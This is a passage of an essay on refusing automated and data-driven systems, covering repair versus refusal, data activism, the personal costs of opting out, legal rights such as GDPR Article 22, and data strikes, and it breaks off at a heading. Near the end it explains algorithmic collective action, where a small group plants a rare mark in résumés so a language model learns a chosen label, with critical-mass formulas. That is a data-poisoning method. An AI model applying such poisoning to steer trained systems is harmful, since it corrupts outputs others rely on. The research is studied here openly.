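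Refusing to estimate kidney function at all would have been a poor alternative, because doctors need some measure of how sick each patient is. Scrapping only the old equation would have helped future patients but would not have restored the time patients had already lost. Dropping race from the equation still rejected part of the system, so the case is a better argument against all-or-nothing choices than against refusal itself. Patients also gained no new say, because the network's board made the decision.

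### Staying to be heard

Supporters of participation argue that people who leave a system lose their say in it, as Hirschman warned, and that those who cannot leave lose an ally. Researchers led by Joanna Redden studied automated government systems that had been cancelled or halted and found that officials had often failed to consult the public, particularly the people most affected. Earlier consultation might have prevented some of the harm.

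Seeta Peña Gangadharan, a scholar of refusal, has come close to the same position. In a 2024 conference talk described in *Technological Refusal and the Coming Quantum Internet*, Gangadharan said that campaigns against a technology often begin too late, as with the surveillance France introduced for the Paris Olympics. Gangadharan suggested that critics of the quantum internet, a planned network of quantum computers, join the scientists developing it while they can still change course. Most people would call this participation, but Gangadharan counts it as refusal.

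Participation is closest to refusal when participants can stop a project. Without that power, consultation may be what Arnstein called tokenism. Sasha Costanza-Chock argues for "design justice", in which the people a system will affect most take part in every stage of its design and can reject it. Other scholars don't treat repair and resistance as opposites. *Algorithmic Resistance* (Velkova and Kaun, 2021), for instance, connects resistance with the "politics of repair".

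### What access and transparency leave in place

James and colleagues reply that better access and more transparency usually leave a system's purpose unchanged. Their main example of access is LinkNYC, a network of kiosks that replaced New York's payphones. The city promoted it as free, fast wi-fi for poorer neighbourhoods. James and colleagues cite the scholar Ben Green's claim that its real goal was to make money from data collected from people's devices. They point out that when residents got online, the companies behind the kiosks also got access to the residents. People with broadband at home could ignore the kiosks, but others had little choice.

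The danger is plausible, but the evidence is limited. James and colleagues do not report how many people gained a useful connection, what the companies did with the data or whether anyone was harmed. A supporter of repair would keep the wi-fi and ban the tracking. Whether that could work would depend on who paid for the kiosks. James and colleagues are right to worry that partnerships between cities and companies can hide such arrangements from the public.

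Their main example of the limits of transparency is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used averaging to calculate, often wrongly, how much welfare recipients owed the government. Explaining the calculation would be little use to recipients without a practical way to contest it. Recipients had to prove through cumbersome websites that they did not owe the money, and the government could take it from former recipients while their appeals were still open.

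But as James and colleagues acknowledge, the government never made a credible claim to transparency, so Robodebt isn't evidence that transparency fails. Because the averaging was an explicit rule, outsiders could identify the error and challenge it, as Kleinberg and colleagues would expect. The scheme was found unlawful, but only after it had harmed many people.

Full disclosure can also fail to address people's objections. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a sensor-filled district in Toronto, with the data open to everyone. A campaign called #BlockSidewalk grew from about 30 residents to more than 1,000. Many worried about privacy, but they also objected to a private company shaping part of their city, which publishing the data would not have changed. Sidewalk Labs withdrew in 2020, citing business concerns related to the pandemic, so it is hard to tell how much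 the campaign contributed.

Design fixes have similar limits, which is why Maya Indira Ganesh and Emanuel Moss worry, in *Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms*, about criticism that "filters up" to large companies. One case they discuss is Kronos, software that Starbucks used to schedule shifts. It gave a single mother an 8 a.m. start, so she had to get up at 5 a.m. for a three-hour journey to childcare and then work. Better software could have given her a later shift, but not affordable housing near childcare.

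They are right about the deeper cause, but the fix can still be worthwhile. A later shift would have helped her that week, whereas cheaper housing could take years. A design fix does harm mainly if it ends the pressure for larger changes. Researchers could check whether this happens by following campaigns after a company has made its changes.

James and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of refusal. Welfare recipients could not refuse Robodebt, since ignoring a demand only brought further penalties, and James and colleagues had yet to find widespread collective refusal in social welfare. They worry that governments and companies could adopt the language of refusal and dismiss every complaint by saying that people could "just say no".

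### Fighting data with data

People who stay and argue with officials often collect their own figures. *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism* (Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta, 2025) examines when this helps, using three campaigns over housing and public services.

In Khayelitsha, a township near Cape Town, the Social Justice Coalition, an activist group, organised residents to check sanitation services against what the city had promised. The survey got neighbours talking about problems they shared. The city rejected the findings, and a second survey was no more successful, so the organisers planned a third that would be too rigorous to attack. They had only three days to collect and analyse the data before a public meeting with elected officials. Residents offered political explanations for the failing services, but the organisers largely set these aside because the available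 data could not support them. A later guide for activists warned of a "data trap", in which officials determined to reject the findings can always ask for more evidence.

The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, in the San Francisco Bay Area, had better results from counting. It combined several sets of records to show that property speculators were exploiting a law meant for longtime landlords who wanted to leave the rental market. The speculators bought old buildings, evicted the tenants and sold the flats. The project later built EvictorBook, which lets tenants enter their address and see their landlord's other properties and past evictions. Without it, tenants may not know that their landlord, hidden behind several companies, has evicted people elsewhere. The project's members also found that their maps didn't show what eviction was like, so they added long interviews with people who had faced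 it.

Counting seems to help a campaign most when it gives people information they lacked and can use themselves. It tends to narrow a campaign when everyone already knows about the problem and activists collect figures only because officials demand them. Andrus and colleagues find that data were much more useful for mobilising communities than for persuading institutions. The kidney case is a partial exception. Old laboratory results did restore patients' waiting time, but the transplant network had already agreed to act on them.

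Seattle clears homeless people's camps and publishes a dashboard showing how many offers of shelter it has made and how much "debris" it has removed, which came to more than a million pounds in the last quarter of 2023. A group called Stop the Sweeps documents the clearances without using figures. Its members go to the camps, help people move and post what they see. They have shown city employees throwing away a disabled person's mobility aid, which the city may well count as debris. They also report that some people received no offer of shelter, and that others were offered a place in a crowded hall that they could not accept.

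Andrus and colleagues call this "generative epistemological refusal", meaning that the group rejects the city's account of the problem and provides another. They doubt that rival statistics would achieve more, and they think collecting them could take time away from helping people. This may be right, but they relied on public posts and events and did not interview the group's members. They found no post that mentioned the dashboard, so the group may not have been responding to it. They also don't report that the city changed its policy, so it is hard to say whether refusing to count worked better than counting.

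### Phone masts and vaccines

People who refuse vaccines or attack phone masts also reject a technology, often in groups and for political reasons. The definition of refusal that covers the Arkansas campaign and the Google employees covers them too. Critics can fairly ask why scholars admire some refusals and deplore others.

Gangadharan raised this problem in the same talk. The answer, according to *Technological Refusal and the Coming Quantum Internet*, was that populism seeks to divide people and assert supremacy, while other forms of technological disobedience need not. That distinction excludes some movements, but not a parent who refuses a vaccine out of fear for a child, or someone who burns a mast because they believe it is making the neighbours ill, since neither wants supremacy. Strikes and boycotts also often divide people on purpose. Gangadharan also proposed using "refusal" partly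 as a normative term, so that it need not include violent groups. But if only justified acts count as refusal, the claim that refusal is justified becomes true by definition.

James and colleagues describe refusal as building solidarity, contesting hierarchy and opening up alternatives. Groups opposed to vaccines can do all three by supporting one another, defying medical authorities and recommending other treatments. James and colleagues also quote a modern Luddite principle that a technology is worthwhile only if it benefits society. This principle does distinguish opposition to vaccines or phone masts from opposition to harmful technologies, because vaccines prevent serious disease and phone masts carry emergency calls. But it is a test of the technology more than of the refusal, and applying it takes the kind of evidence about benefits and harms that supporters of repair ask for.

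Deferring to experts would not be a safe rule either. For about two decades, a Black patient who rejected the race-based kidney equation would have contradicted medical authority and been right. That refusal was reasonable because the evidence behind the equation was weak. The evidence for standard childhood vaccines is far stronger, so the same reasoning does not excuse refusing them.

A refusal should also be judged by its effects on other people. Deleting an account mostly affects the person who does it, but refusing a measles vaccine endangers babies who are too young to have it, and burning a phone mast can cut off a whole neighbourhood. An absolute rule against harming others would condemn most strikes, and the airport drivers who made passengers pay more. Whether a refusal is justified depends on how much harm it does, what it might achieve, and whether a milder method was available.

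The same test can count against refusals that scholars tend to admire. If Grimon and Mills are right about the Colorado tool's effects, more children would have ended up in hospital if campaigners had stopped it.

### The facts in dispute

Part of this dispute is about authority, which evidence will not settle. A Mohawk who denies Canada's right to govern Kahnawà:ke need not accept that right just because a Canadian programme works well. Much of the rest concerns facts about particular systems, starting with what replaces a system after it is removed. The Colorado trial suggests that social workers in one county made worse decisions without the scores. Answering the question for Arkansas would require comparing the care people received under the algorithm with the care they received afterwards.

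The two sides also expect different things of the organisations that carry out repairs. The transplant network ordered every kidney programme in the country to correct waiting times, but most Black candidates still received no credit. A company that promises to fix its own software, with no regulator checking, may well do less. But organisations that will not repair a system properly may not replace it with anything better.

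James and colleagues expect access and transparency to help surveillance spread. Their worry is reasonable, since even the safeguards that Kleinberg and colleagues want would require organisations to keep more data. Neither side has compared repaired systems with similar unrepaired ones to see whether the repaired ones collect more information or last longer. Researchers could more easily find out how often officials change or cancel a plan after consulting the people it affects, and whether they do so more often when those people can credibly threaten to refuse.

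## What refusing costs a person, and who can afford it

A threat to refuse is effective only if people can bear to carry it out. The sociologist Janet Vertesi, who had already given up Google, learned what refusing can require when she tried to hide her pregnancy from marketing companies. Marketers value expectant mothers because new parents make expensive choices that become habits. According to a newspaper report that Vertesi cites in *My Experiment Opting Out of Big Data* (2014), learning that one woman was pregnant could be as valuable to marketers as having basic personal details for 200 people.

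Vertesi and her husband told friends and relatives about the pregnancy by phone and asked them not to mention it online. She did not click on baby-related links on social media, and she used Tor to visit a parenting website and look up names. She paid cash for everything from vitamins to maternity clothes and turned down loyalty cards, however good the discount. She opened an Amazon account under an email address on a private server, paid with gift cards bought with cash, and had her parcels sent to a locker.

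The plan depended on other people's discretion. Seven months in, an uncle congratulated her in a Facebook message, and she immediately deleted the thread and unfriended him. He protested that he hadn't posted it on her wall. Another relative, who assumed that Facebook messages were private, made the same mistake a few weeks later.

When the couple needed a pushchair, Vertesi's husband went to a corner shop to buy enough gift cards to pay for it. According to a sign behind the cashier, the shop reserved the right to limit purchases of prepaid cards and had to report "excessive transactions" to the authorities. Criminals also like cash, prepaid cards and Tor, so a family avoiding advertisements looked much like one with something to hide. Vertesi does not say that anyone reported them, so the suspicion may not have harmed them, though their efforts did lead to quarrels with relatives.

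Hiding from every company at once is unusually hard, and someone who only wanted fewer nappy advertisements could do much less. But Vertesi went on refusing after the baby was born, and the difficulties continued. In *The Mars Rover Isn't Stealing Our Data, with Janet Vertesi*, an interview for Reimagining the Internet, she describes soldering together her own phone, which did not do what she needed, and then buying a series of phones with an alternative operating system. Large email providers treated messages from her private server as spam, and a colleague asked whether she was going to make it hard to share documents. Vertesi, a Princeton professor who used to build her own computers, calls living like this "a privilege" and readily admits that not everybody can do it.

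### The charge of privilege

Critics have often made the same point about refusers, usually less kindly. *Media refusal and conspicuous non-consumption* (Portwood-Stacer, 2013) draws on about 100 publications about people who refused Facebook and on interviews with 20 refusers. Observers could easily take a public refusal as a display of superior taste, like announcing that one doesn't own a television. The media scholar Laura Portwood-Stacer told Bowe (2013), in *Facebook refusal*, that some refusers invited this reading by making themselves sound "too cool" for the site. She concluded that refusing is a limited political tactic, because people who see only snobbery in it are unlikely to copy it.

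In *How We Talk About Media Refusal, Part 3*, Portwood-Stacer considers who is in a position to refuse media, drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Bourdieu argued that people choose by taste only when they are sure of meeting their material needs, since a starving person doesn't turn down a meal over its flavour. Media meet needs too, such as keeping in touch with family and colleagues. The Society Pages (2012) applied the argument to Facebook, suggesting that leaving can be a way to show that one is too well connected to need it. Neither essay claims this is true of every refuser, and Portwood-Stacer recognises that many people leave over privacy or exploitation.

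The charge became sharper in 2018, when a campaign urged people to delete their Facebook accounts after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of users' data. Jillian York, who writes on digital rights, replied that people with chronic illnesses or relatives around the world could lose a vital safety net. Rashad Robinson, who led the civil rights organisation Color of Change, compared people who quit Facebook to families who opt out of bad schools and leave others behind.

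The philosopher Robert Mark Simpson, in *The Ethics of Quitting Social Media*, accepts much of this. He finds it plausible that disadvantaged people lose more by leaving, because they rely more on social media for contacts and have less time to keep up friendships by other means. He gives reasons for this but no measurements. He also agrees that it is insulting to urge people to quit while ignoring what they would lose.

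But he rejects the comparison with schools, because a person who leaves Facebook takes nothing from anyone, while a family that moves to a better school district gains an advantage at the expense of those who stay. Many people stay on a social network mainly because others are there, so each departure makes the next a little easier. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argues that privileged people have a special duty to leave, since they can best withstand the disadvantages of leaving early.

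This answers the moral charge well, at least for social networks. But it does little for a woman whose relatives abroad are all on Facebook this year, because she benefits only if enough others leave. It also applies poorly to systems that people don't join to connect with each other. A professor who turns down a loyalty card doesn't make it easier for a poorer shopper to do without the discount.

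### Refusal by people with little to spare

Seeta Peña Gangadharan disputes the idea, also suggested by the charge of privilege, that refusers are mostly comfortable people. Our Data Bodies, a research collective that Gangadharan helps to lead, interviewed nearly 140 people who were struggling to get by in Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles. In *Technologies of control and our right of refusal*, Gangadharan reports that the interviewees' primary response to data-driven systems was refusal. They went to great lengths to correct records that misdescribed them, fed systems misleading information, and left social media to escape targeting and abuse.

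The people Gangadharan describes had stronger reasons to refuse than most professors do. A woman in Charlotte whom she calls Jill had pleaded guilty to passing worthless cheques in 2003. Almost 15 years later, the record still kept her in temporary and contract jobs. Another woman, a student in a computer class for low-income adults, searched for her own name the first time she went online, and the top result was an old arrest record.

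According to the abstract of a talk in the University of Cambridge's *Digital Exclusion*, Gangadharan sees self-exclusion of this kind as a way for marginalised groups to decide what sort of technological world they want to belong to. It need not mean rejecting all technology.

The interviews show that people without privilege also refuse, but not that poorer people can do so without losing much. Gangadharan does not report how many of the 140 took each kind of action, what they lost by it or whether it worked. Correcting a record is also closer to repair than to refusal. Jill could leave social media, but she could not remove herself from the records that employers checked.

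### Older Korean immigrants and online banking

*Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement*, the study of older Korean immigrants who shared links through KakaoTalk, covers costs in more detail. In November and December 2024, its two researchers recruited 29 people through a Korean Buddhist temple and a senior day-care centre in the New York area. One researcher, a bilingual social worker, interviewed them in Korean, usually for 45 to 60 minutes, about the technology they used, what they avoided and who helped them. A faulty app deleted seven recordings, which left 22 interviews to analyse, 20 of them with women.

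"Pragmatic disengagement" is the study's term for turning down technologies that seem too risky or emotionally draining while keeping the useful ones. Online banking was a common example. One woman said she knew she would be unable to sort things out if something went wrong, partly because she would have to do it in English. She did not distrust the technology itself. Another participant's bank had locked her account while she was travelling. Unlocking it took three days, with half-hour waits on the phone and security questions whose answers she had forgotten.

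The charge of privilege overlooks that these women could lose more by using the service than by refusing it. A fluent English speaker with a locked account spends a tiresome afternoon fixing it, while someone who struggles with the language may lose access to her money for days. But refusing was manageable only because the bank still had a branch to visit. If the branch closed, refusing would become much harder, through no choice of the customer's.

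Getting help also had drawbacks. One woman's son told her that if she couldn't use something, she shouldn't use it, and she wondered whether he would look down on her when she was older and truly needed him. Another preferred to tip the staff at a Verizon shop $20 or $30 for help, because she was more comfortable paying a stranger than asking her son again.

The researchers interpret these choices as refusal in McGranahan's sense, between equals. That fits some participants better than others. People who turned off political videos because of the constant bickering had made up their minds. But one woman said she wanted to try Apple Pay and lacked the courage, so she is closer to Wyatt's excluded non-users. Patient help in Korean might well change her decision, and withholding it out of respect for her supposed refusal would be a mistake. The day-care centre had presented the interviews as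 a kind of smartphone coaching, so they may have attracted people who wanted that help.

### Users and subjects

*For the Moment, I Am Not Scrolling*, an essay on digital disengagement, calls going off the grid a choice for "a privileged few" and a "non-choice" for most people. How true this is depends on whether a person is a user of the technology or a subject of it. A user operates the technology and can usually stop, though they lose something by stopping. A subject is someone others use it on, such as a benefit claimant, tenant, suspect or employee. Many people are both, like a courier who uses an app to find addresses while the company uses it to rate the courier.

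People subjected to a technology often have no way to switch it off. One of Gangadharan's interviewees said that tenants in public housing in Los Angeles had to show every year that they were still poor enough to stay. In a post for the LSE, Gangadharan explains that the city's Coordinated Entry System helps decide which homeless people get housing. Someone who withholds their details is unlikely to get a place. Governments can put ordinary users in a similar position by making online services compulsory. In a 2024 doctoral thesis, Nino Carreras calls this "compulsory digital self-reliance" and argues that it undermines people's dignity and self-determination.

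Some people do not know there is anything to refuse. From 2016 to 2019, Amsterdam used two data models to select more than 300 children and young adults for the Top400, a crime prevention scheme that intervenes in their lives for at least two years. One model selected 125 who had been in contact with the police but had not been arrested or charged. Fieke Jansen recounts in *People's Practices in the Face of Data Power*, a chapter by Crooks, D'Ignazio and colleagues, that the city advised staff not to mention the word "algorithm" when a parent asked why a child was on the list. Mothers told a documentary maker they were afraid that speaking publicly might bring more stigma and reprisals.

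Jansen documents the mothers' fear but no reprisal. Elsewhere, though, refusers have lost income. In Ireland, the welfare department required claimants to register for a Public Services Card, which included providing a facial image for software to compare with others. In August 2017 the Irish Times reported that the department had stopped the pension of a woman in her seventies who would not register. She had gone without it for about 18 months and was owed some €13,000. In 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission found that the department had lacked a valid legal basis for collecting people's facial data, and fined it €550,000.

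Workers who refuse a technology can be dismissed. Jeremy Lee, a casual employee at a Superior Wood sawmill in Queensland, Australia, refused to clock in with a fingerprint scanner because he did not want to hand over his biometric data. The company dismissed him in February 2018. He lost his first case, but in May 2019 the full bench of the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, ruled the dismissal unfair. The bench doubted that any consent he gave under threat of dismissal would have been genuine. Benjamin had made a similar argument about asylum seekers and DNA tests.

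In each case an official body found fault with the demand, but only after the person had lost income. Lee pursued his claim for more than a year. Someone with rent due might have given a fingerprint on the first day, and nobody would have recorded an objection.

### What the law offers in late 2026

A legal right to refuse could spare people such penalties. The three most relevant laws differ in who can use them and how easily an organisation can avoid them.

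| Law | Who has the right | What they can demand | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | People whose data an organisation handles under the GDPR, including customers, claimants, tenants and employees | Not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents |
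| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | California residents, including employees and job applicants, dealing with larger businesses | To opt out of automation in significant decisions on finance, housing, education, work or healthcare | The business offers an appeal to a human being; certain uses in hiring, admissions, pay and allocating work |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | That a human being decides whether to suspend or close their account | Covers platform work only |

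Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would probably not cover a tool like the one in Colorado, where social workers saw a score and then made their own decision. Courts have stopped some organisations from using a token human to avoid the rule. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

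The exceptions are broad. If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, legislators choose the safeguards. This leaves benefit claimants more exposed than bank customers, because a welfare agency can often rely on a statute. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police decisions about suspects.

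The EU may soon loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the regulation as part of a package to cut businesses' costs (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Its draft would let a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU 2026, *Digital rulebook*). The EU institutions must now negotiate (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 still applies.

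A European Trade Union Institute study concludes that the European Commission's proposal to simplify its digital rules weakens the data rights of all workers in the EU (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Uber drivers, for instance, have used the GDPR to obtain their data and defend their rights at work. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, insists that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (quoted in Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

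California's rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, so nobody can yet insist on the opt-out. The rules apply to companies with annual revenue above about $26 million and to some that trade in personal data. They do not apply to government agencies, so they would not have helped people like the Arkansas claimants. A business can also avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The most useful provision for employees may be an older one in the state's privacy law, which prohibits businesses from retaliating against people who use their rights.

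Appealing to a human is different from having a human decide in the first place, because a person who appeals has already lost the loan or the job and has to persuade somebody to reverse the result. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to make the most serious decisions, and EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The United States has no general federal right to a human alternative, though the White House proposed one in its nonbinding 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

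Few figures exist on how often people use these rights. Counting requests would also be a poor measure of Article 22, since the Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. By 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had found just over 70 court rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents about automated decisions under the GDPR across Europe. That is very few for a law that protects hundreds of millions of people, although the count leaves out complaints that organisations settled privately.

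People who never object may be content, or they may not know what they have agreed to. In two experiments that Jonathan Obar describes in the chapter by Crooks and colleagues, volunteers signed up for a fictitious social network. Of 543 undergraduates, 93 per cent accepted terms that gave the company their first-born child. Of 500 people aged 50 and over, 83 per cent agreed to hand over a kidney or another organ. Most had not opened the privacy policy. The GDPR requires more than this for explicit consent, but the results are a reason not to treat a click as evidence of a decision.

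Those who do try to use their rights can find it exhausting. In 2020 Ana Pop Stefanija asked 47 people to keep diaries while they tried to find out what information social media platforms had about them. The participants ran into hidden settings, incomplete answers and files in formats they could not read. One spent months writing to a platform and got "absolutely nowhere closer" to her data. "What could I have done: Refused?" she wrote. The participants wanted platforms to build in visible ways to refuse, such as buttons and reminders, which would make refusal easier for people without technical skills. These features would not help someone whose employer or welfare office required the data.

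### Opting out of AI

AI makes individual refusal even harder, according to the ethicist Odia Kane in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, an essay published by the research institute Data & Society in June 2026. People usually hear that they can turn off a setting or stop using the product. Kane calls both "false or incongruent choices."

When people use settings to limit what one company collects, companies can still get the data from other sources. A person may turn off location tracking for a social network while a ride-hailing app continues to record their location. Companies can also infer things about people from data that others supply. Giving up a smartphone altogether prevents more of this, but it may cut a person off from their community and so force them to choose between privacy and community, both of which most people reasonably want.

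Kane compares this with medical and social research, where participants should learn what a study is for and can withdraw. AI makes even that standard harder to meet. Some studies use phone data and machine learning to predict mental health conditions, and researchers may be unable to explain how the software reaches its conclusions. Kane proposes that researchers state clearly why they are using AI and how far they can keep the data from commercial companies. This proposal is sensible and more achievable than a general right to opt out, because an ethics board can stop a study that does not comply, while no comparable body reviews an ordinary app before people start using it.

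Kane still thinks people can say no, with examples ranging from "analog bags" filled with things to do offline to white-collar workers who resist using AI in their jobs. The bag costs almost nothing, and it may improve someone's afternoon without affecting any company's plans. California's ride-hailing drivers have a harder problem, because refusing to ride in self-driving cars would not stop those cars from taking their work. The drivers have begun to organise and press for regulation.

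## How many people must refuse before a system is affected

A person can bear all the hardship of refusing without changing how a system works, because most automated systems rely on data or money from a great many people. How many others must join depends mainly on how they refuse. A group that alters its data can be much smaller than one that withholds it, and customers who stop paying affect a company whether or not its software gets worse.

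### What other people's data reveal

A platform may still learn about people after they leave it. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) estimated how accurately anyone could predict the next word a Twitter user would write. They collected about 31 million public posts from 927 users and the 15 people each of them mentioned most. A typical user's own past posts left about 6.6 bits of uncertainty about the next word, equivalent to guessing among about 97 words from a vocabulary of 5,000. They calculated that even a perfect method using those posts could predict the next word correctly about 53 per cent of the time.

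Posts from eight or nine of a user's contacts allowed the same accuracy without any of the user's own posts. With more contacts, the maximum accuracy rose to about 61 per cent, and adding the user's own posts raised it only to 64 per cent. Bagrow and colleagues conclude that a platform could keep about 95 per cent of the achievable accuracy after someone deleted their account.

That figure overstates how much friends reveal. Posts by random strangers gave an upper limit of about 51 per cent, since people who write in English use many of the same phrases and discuss the same news. Friends' posts added about ten percentage points to that, and the user's own posts added another three. By that measure, friends still supplied about three-quarters of what was distinctive about a person. All these figures are upper limits on prediction, and the people in the study were still on Twitter, talking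 to the friends whose posts were used to predict theirs.

Barocas and Levy (2020), in *Privacy Dependencies*, describe three ways one person's privacy depends on other people. An observer can learn about someone through their social ties, their similarity to others, or their difference from others. For example, relatives share DNA, but genetic testing companies ask only one person for permission before processing a profile, as a review in Jotwell points out.

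Difference is the least obvious of the three, and it depends directly on how many people refuse. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to drivers who let it track them. If nearly all careful drivers accept, the insurer may assume that anyone who declines drives badly. If half of the careful drivers decline, it can infer very little from a refusal.

### Strikes by film viewers

A system may also perform worse when enough people withhold data. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated this with two versions of MovieLens, a set of film ratings that researchers have long used to test recommendation software. The smaller version holds a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, and the larger holds 20 million ratings.

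Vincent and colleagues simulated data strikes, in which people delete their accounts but keep using the service as guests, and boycotts, in which they delete their accounts and leave. The software ranks films for guests by average rating. The researchers held back some of each person's ratings and checked how many of that person's highly rated films (four stars or more) the software would have picked out. They repeated each simulation with many random groups of strikers.

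| A strike by 30 per cent of users | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Number of strikers | About 1,800 | About 41,400 |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit of personalisation lost, users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

Losing half the benefit of personalisation can mean only a small loss of accuracy. In the smaller dataset, personalised recommendations found 77.4 per cent of the films people liked, only 1.4 points more than ranking films by average rating. The strike reduced the figure to 76.7 per cent. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) said that such a strike could cut the system's accuracy by 50 per cent, a far larger effect than in the simulation. Vincent and colleagues argue, however, that small differences can be worth a lot of money, and cite figures from Netflix that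 put the value of personalisation at $1 billion.

The larger dataset, with 20 million ratings, is more discouraging for organisers. Most of the loss fell on the strikers, who had given up their own personal recommendations. Everyone else's recommendations hardly got worse, because the remaining ratings contained most of the same patterns. A strike needed 77 per cent of users to harm the others as much as 30 per cent had in the smaller dataset. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* equates 30 per cent with about 55 million Netflix subscribers, but a strike of that proportion may have even less effect at Netflix than in the larger dataset.

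A turnout of 30 per cent is also optimistic. Vincent and colleagues call it realistic because 28 to 35 per cent of consumers in European and US surveys had boycotted or bought something for political reasons. But those surveys counted anyone who had ever done so, and a single campaign would attract far fewer people.

A boycott by 30 per cent of users had a much larger effect, cutting the share of liked films that the system found from 77.4 to 53.9 per cent. Nearly all of this drop comes from users leaving rather than from worse recommendations. The measure counts every film a departed user liked as a miss, so losing 30 per cent of users would by itself lower the figure to about 54 per cent.

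Smaller groups can do more if they have unusual tastes. When half of the horror fans went on strike, the share of liked films that the service found fell by 0.24 per cent for the remaining horror fans and 0.03 per cent for everyone else. When half of the women went on strike, the loss was about four times as large for other women as for men. Such a strike could help a rival service attract horror fans, but it also mostly hurts people like the strikers, some of whom may rely on the service.

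The simulations cannot show how much deleting old data adds to a strike, because every simulated striker both deleted past ratings and withheld new ones. Someone who only stops rating films leaves years of ratings behind. Even deletion may not be enough if the company has already trained a model on the data. *Data Leverage* (2020), a framework for this kind of action, points out that the effect depends on whether regulators can make companies retrain or delete their models. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*, suggest giving data to a competitor. This avoids part of the problem because the competitor can gain from new data even if the first company never deletes the old data.

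### A mark in a résumé

People who alter their data can have an effect in much smaller numbers. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) work out how much smaller. They imagine a firm that trains a classifier (software that sorts people's data under labels) and a group whose members all change their data in the same way. For example, freelancers might add an unusual dash throughout their résumés and all list the same skill, so that the software learns to connect the dash with the skill.

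The firm trains on a mixture, P = αP\* + (1 − α)P₀, where P₀ is the ordinary data, P\* is the altered data and α is the group's share of the total data.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| α | The group's share of the people whose data the firm uses | 1 per cent |
| y\* | The label that the group wants | "Database administrator" |
| S(α) | Success: the chance that an ordinary person's data would get the label y\* with the mark added | To be calculated |
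| ξ | The largest share of ordinary data that already has the mark | 1 in 1,000 |
| Δ | The largest gap in probability, for ordinary data with the mark, between the likeliest label and y\* | 1, the worst case |
| ε | How far the classifier may fall short of the best possible one | 0, no shortfall |

Hardt and colleagues prove that the group's success is at least

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)] × ξ

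With the values in the table, the middle bracket equals 1. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 freelancers join. All 1,000 have the mark, and so do about 99 of the other 99,000 by chance. The formula subtracts 99/1,000 from 1, so the group succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. If the classifier is slightly worse, with ε at 0.05, the guaranteed success rate drops to 89 per cent.

The rarity of the mark matters as much as the size of the group. Hardt and colleagues call the smallest group that can reach a given level of success the critical mass for that level. If one ordinary résumé in 1,000 has the mark, the formula guarantees 90 per cent success with about 1 per cent of freelancers, but if one in 100 has it, the guarantee requires about 9 per cent.

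They tested the idea on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a platform for freelancers, training a language model more than 2,000 times to tag each résumé with computing skills. When they changed both the text and the label, fewer than 125 altered résumés, or 0.5 per cent of the training data, were enough to control the result consistently. People may not be able to change labels on a platform that assigns them itself. When only people who already had the desired label added the mark, about 10 per cent of them had to take part, or 1 to 5 per cent of all résumés. The model then included the skill among its tags but did not reliably rank it first.

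The mixture formula also explains why withholding data is so much weaker. If a random 1 per cent of freelancers delete their résumés, the remaining résumés have much the same mix of skills and wording as before, and a firm with plenty of data learns the same things from them. Withholding has an effect mainly when data are scarce, or when the people who withhold differ from those who remain, as the horror fans did.

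Adding a mark is an odd sort of refusal, though, since members keep supplying data and want the system to work in their favour. A second strategy, closer to refusal, is to teach the classifier to ignore certain information, such as a sensitive characteristic. Members can do this by submitting the labels people would most likely get if the firm did not have that information. They need to know a lot about the whole population to work out those labels, which they can learn by pooling their data.

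In both cases the firm trains on whatever it receives. A real firm that noticed thousands of odd dashes could remove them, and a second group might be trying to push the classifier in another direction. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups and finds that the outcome depends on their sizes and on how closely their aims align. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) considers firms that use differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one person's data. This protects individuals, but it could also make it harder for a small group to steer the system.

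Even a small group has to persuade people to join. Hardt and colleagues suppose that joining has a cost c, and that people who stay out still get a share γ of the benefit S(α). Joining is then worthwhile only if S(α) is greater than c/(1 − γ). If joining costs 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, S(α) has to exceed 0.4. If outsiders get 90 per cent, it would have to exceed 2, which is impossible because its maximum is 1. A group whose success helps everyone may therefore struggle to recruit self-interested people.

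### Couriers who decline cheap orders

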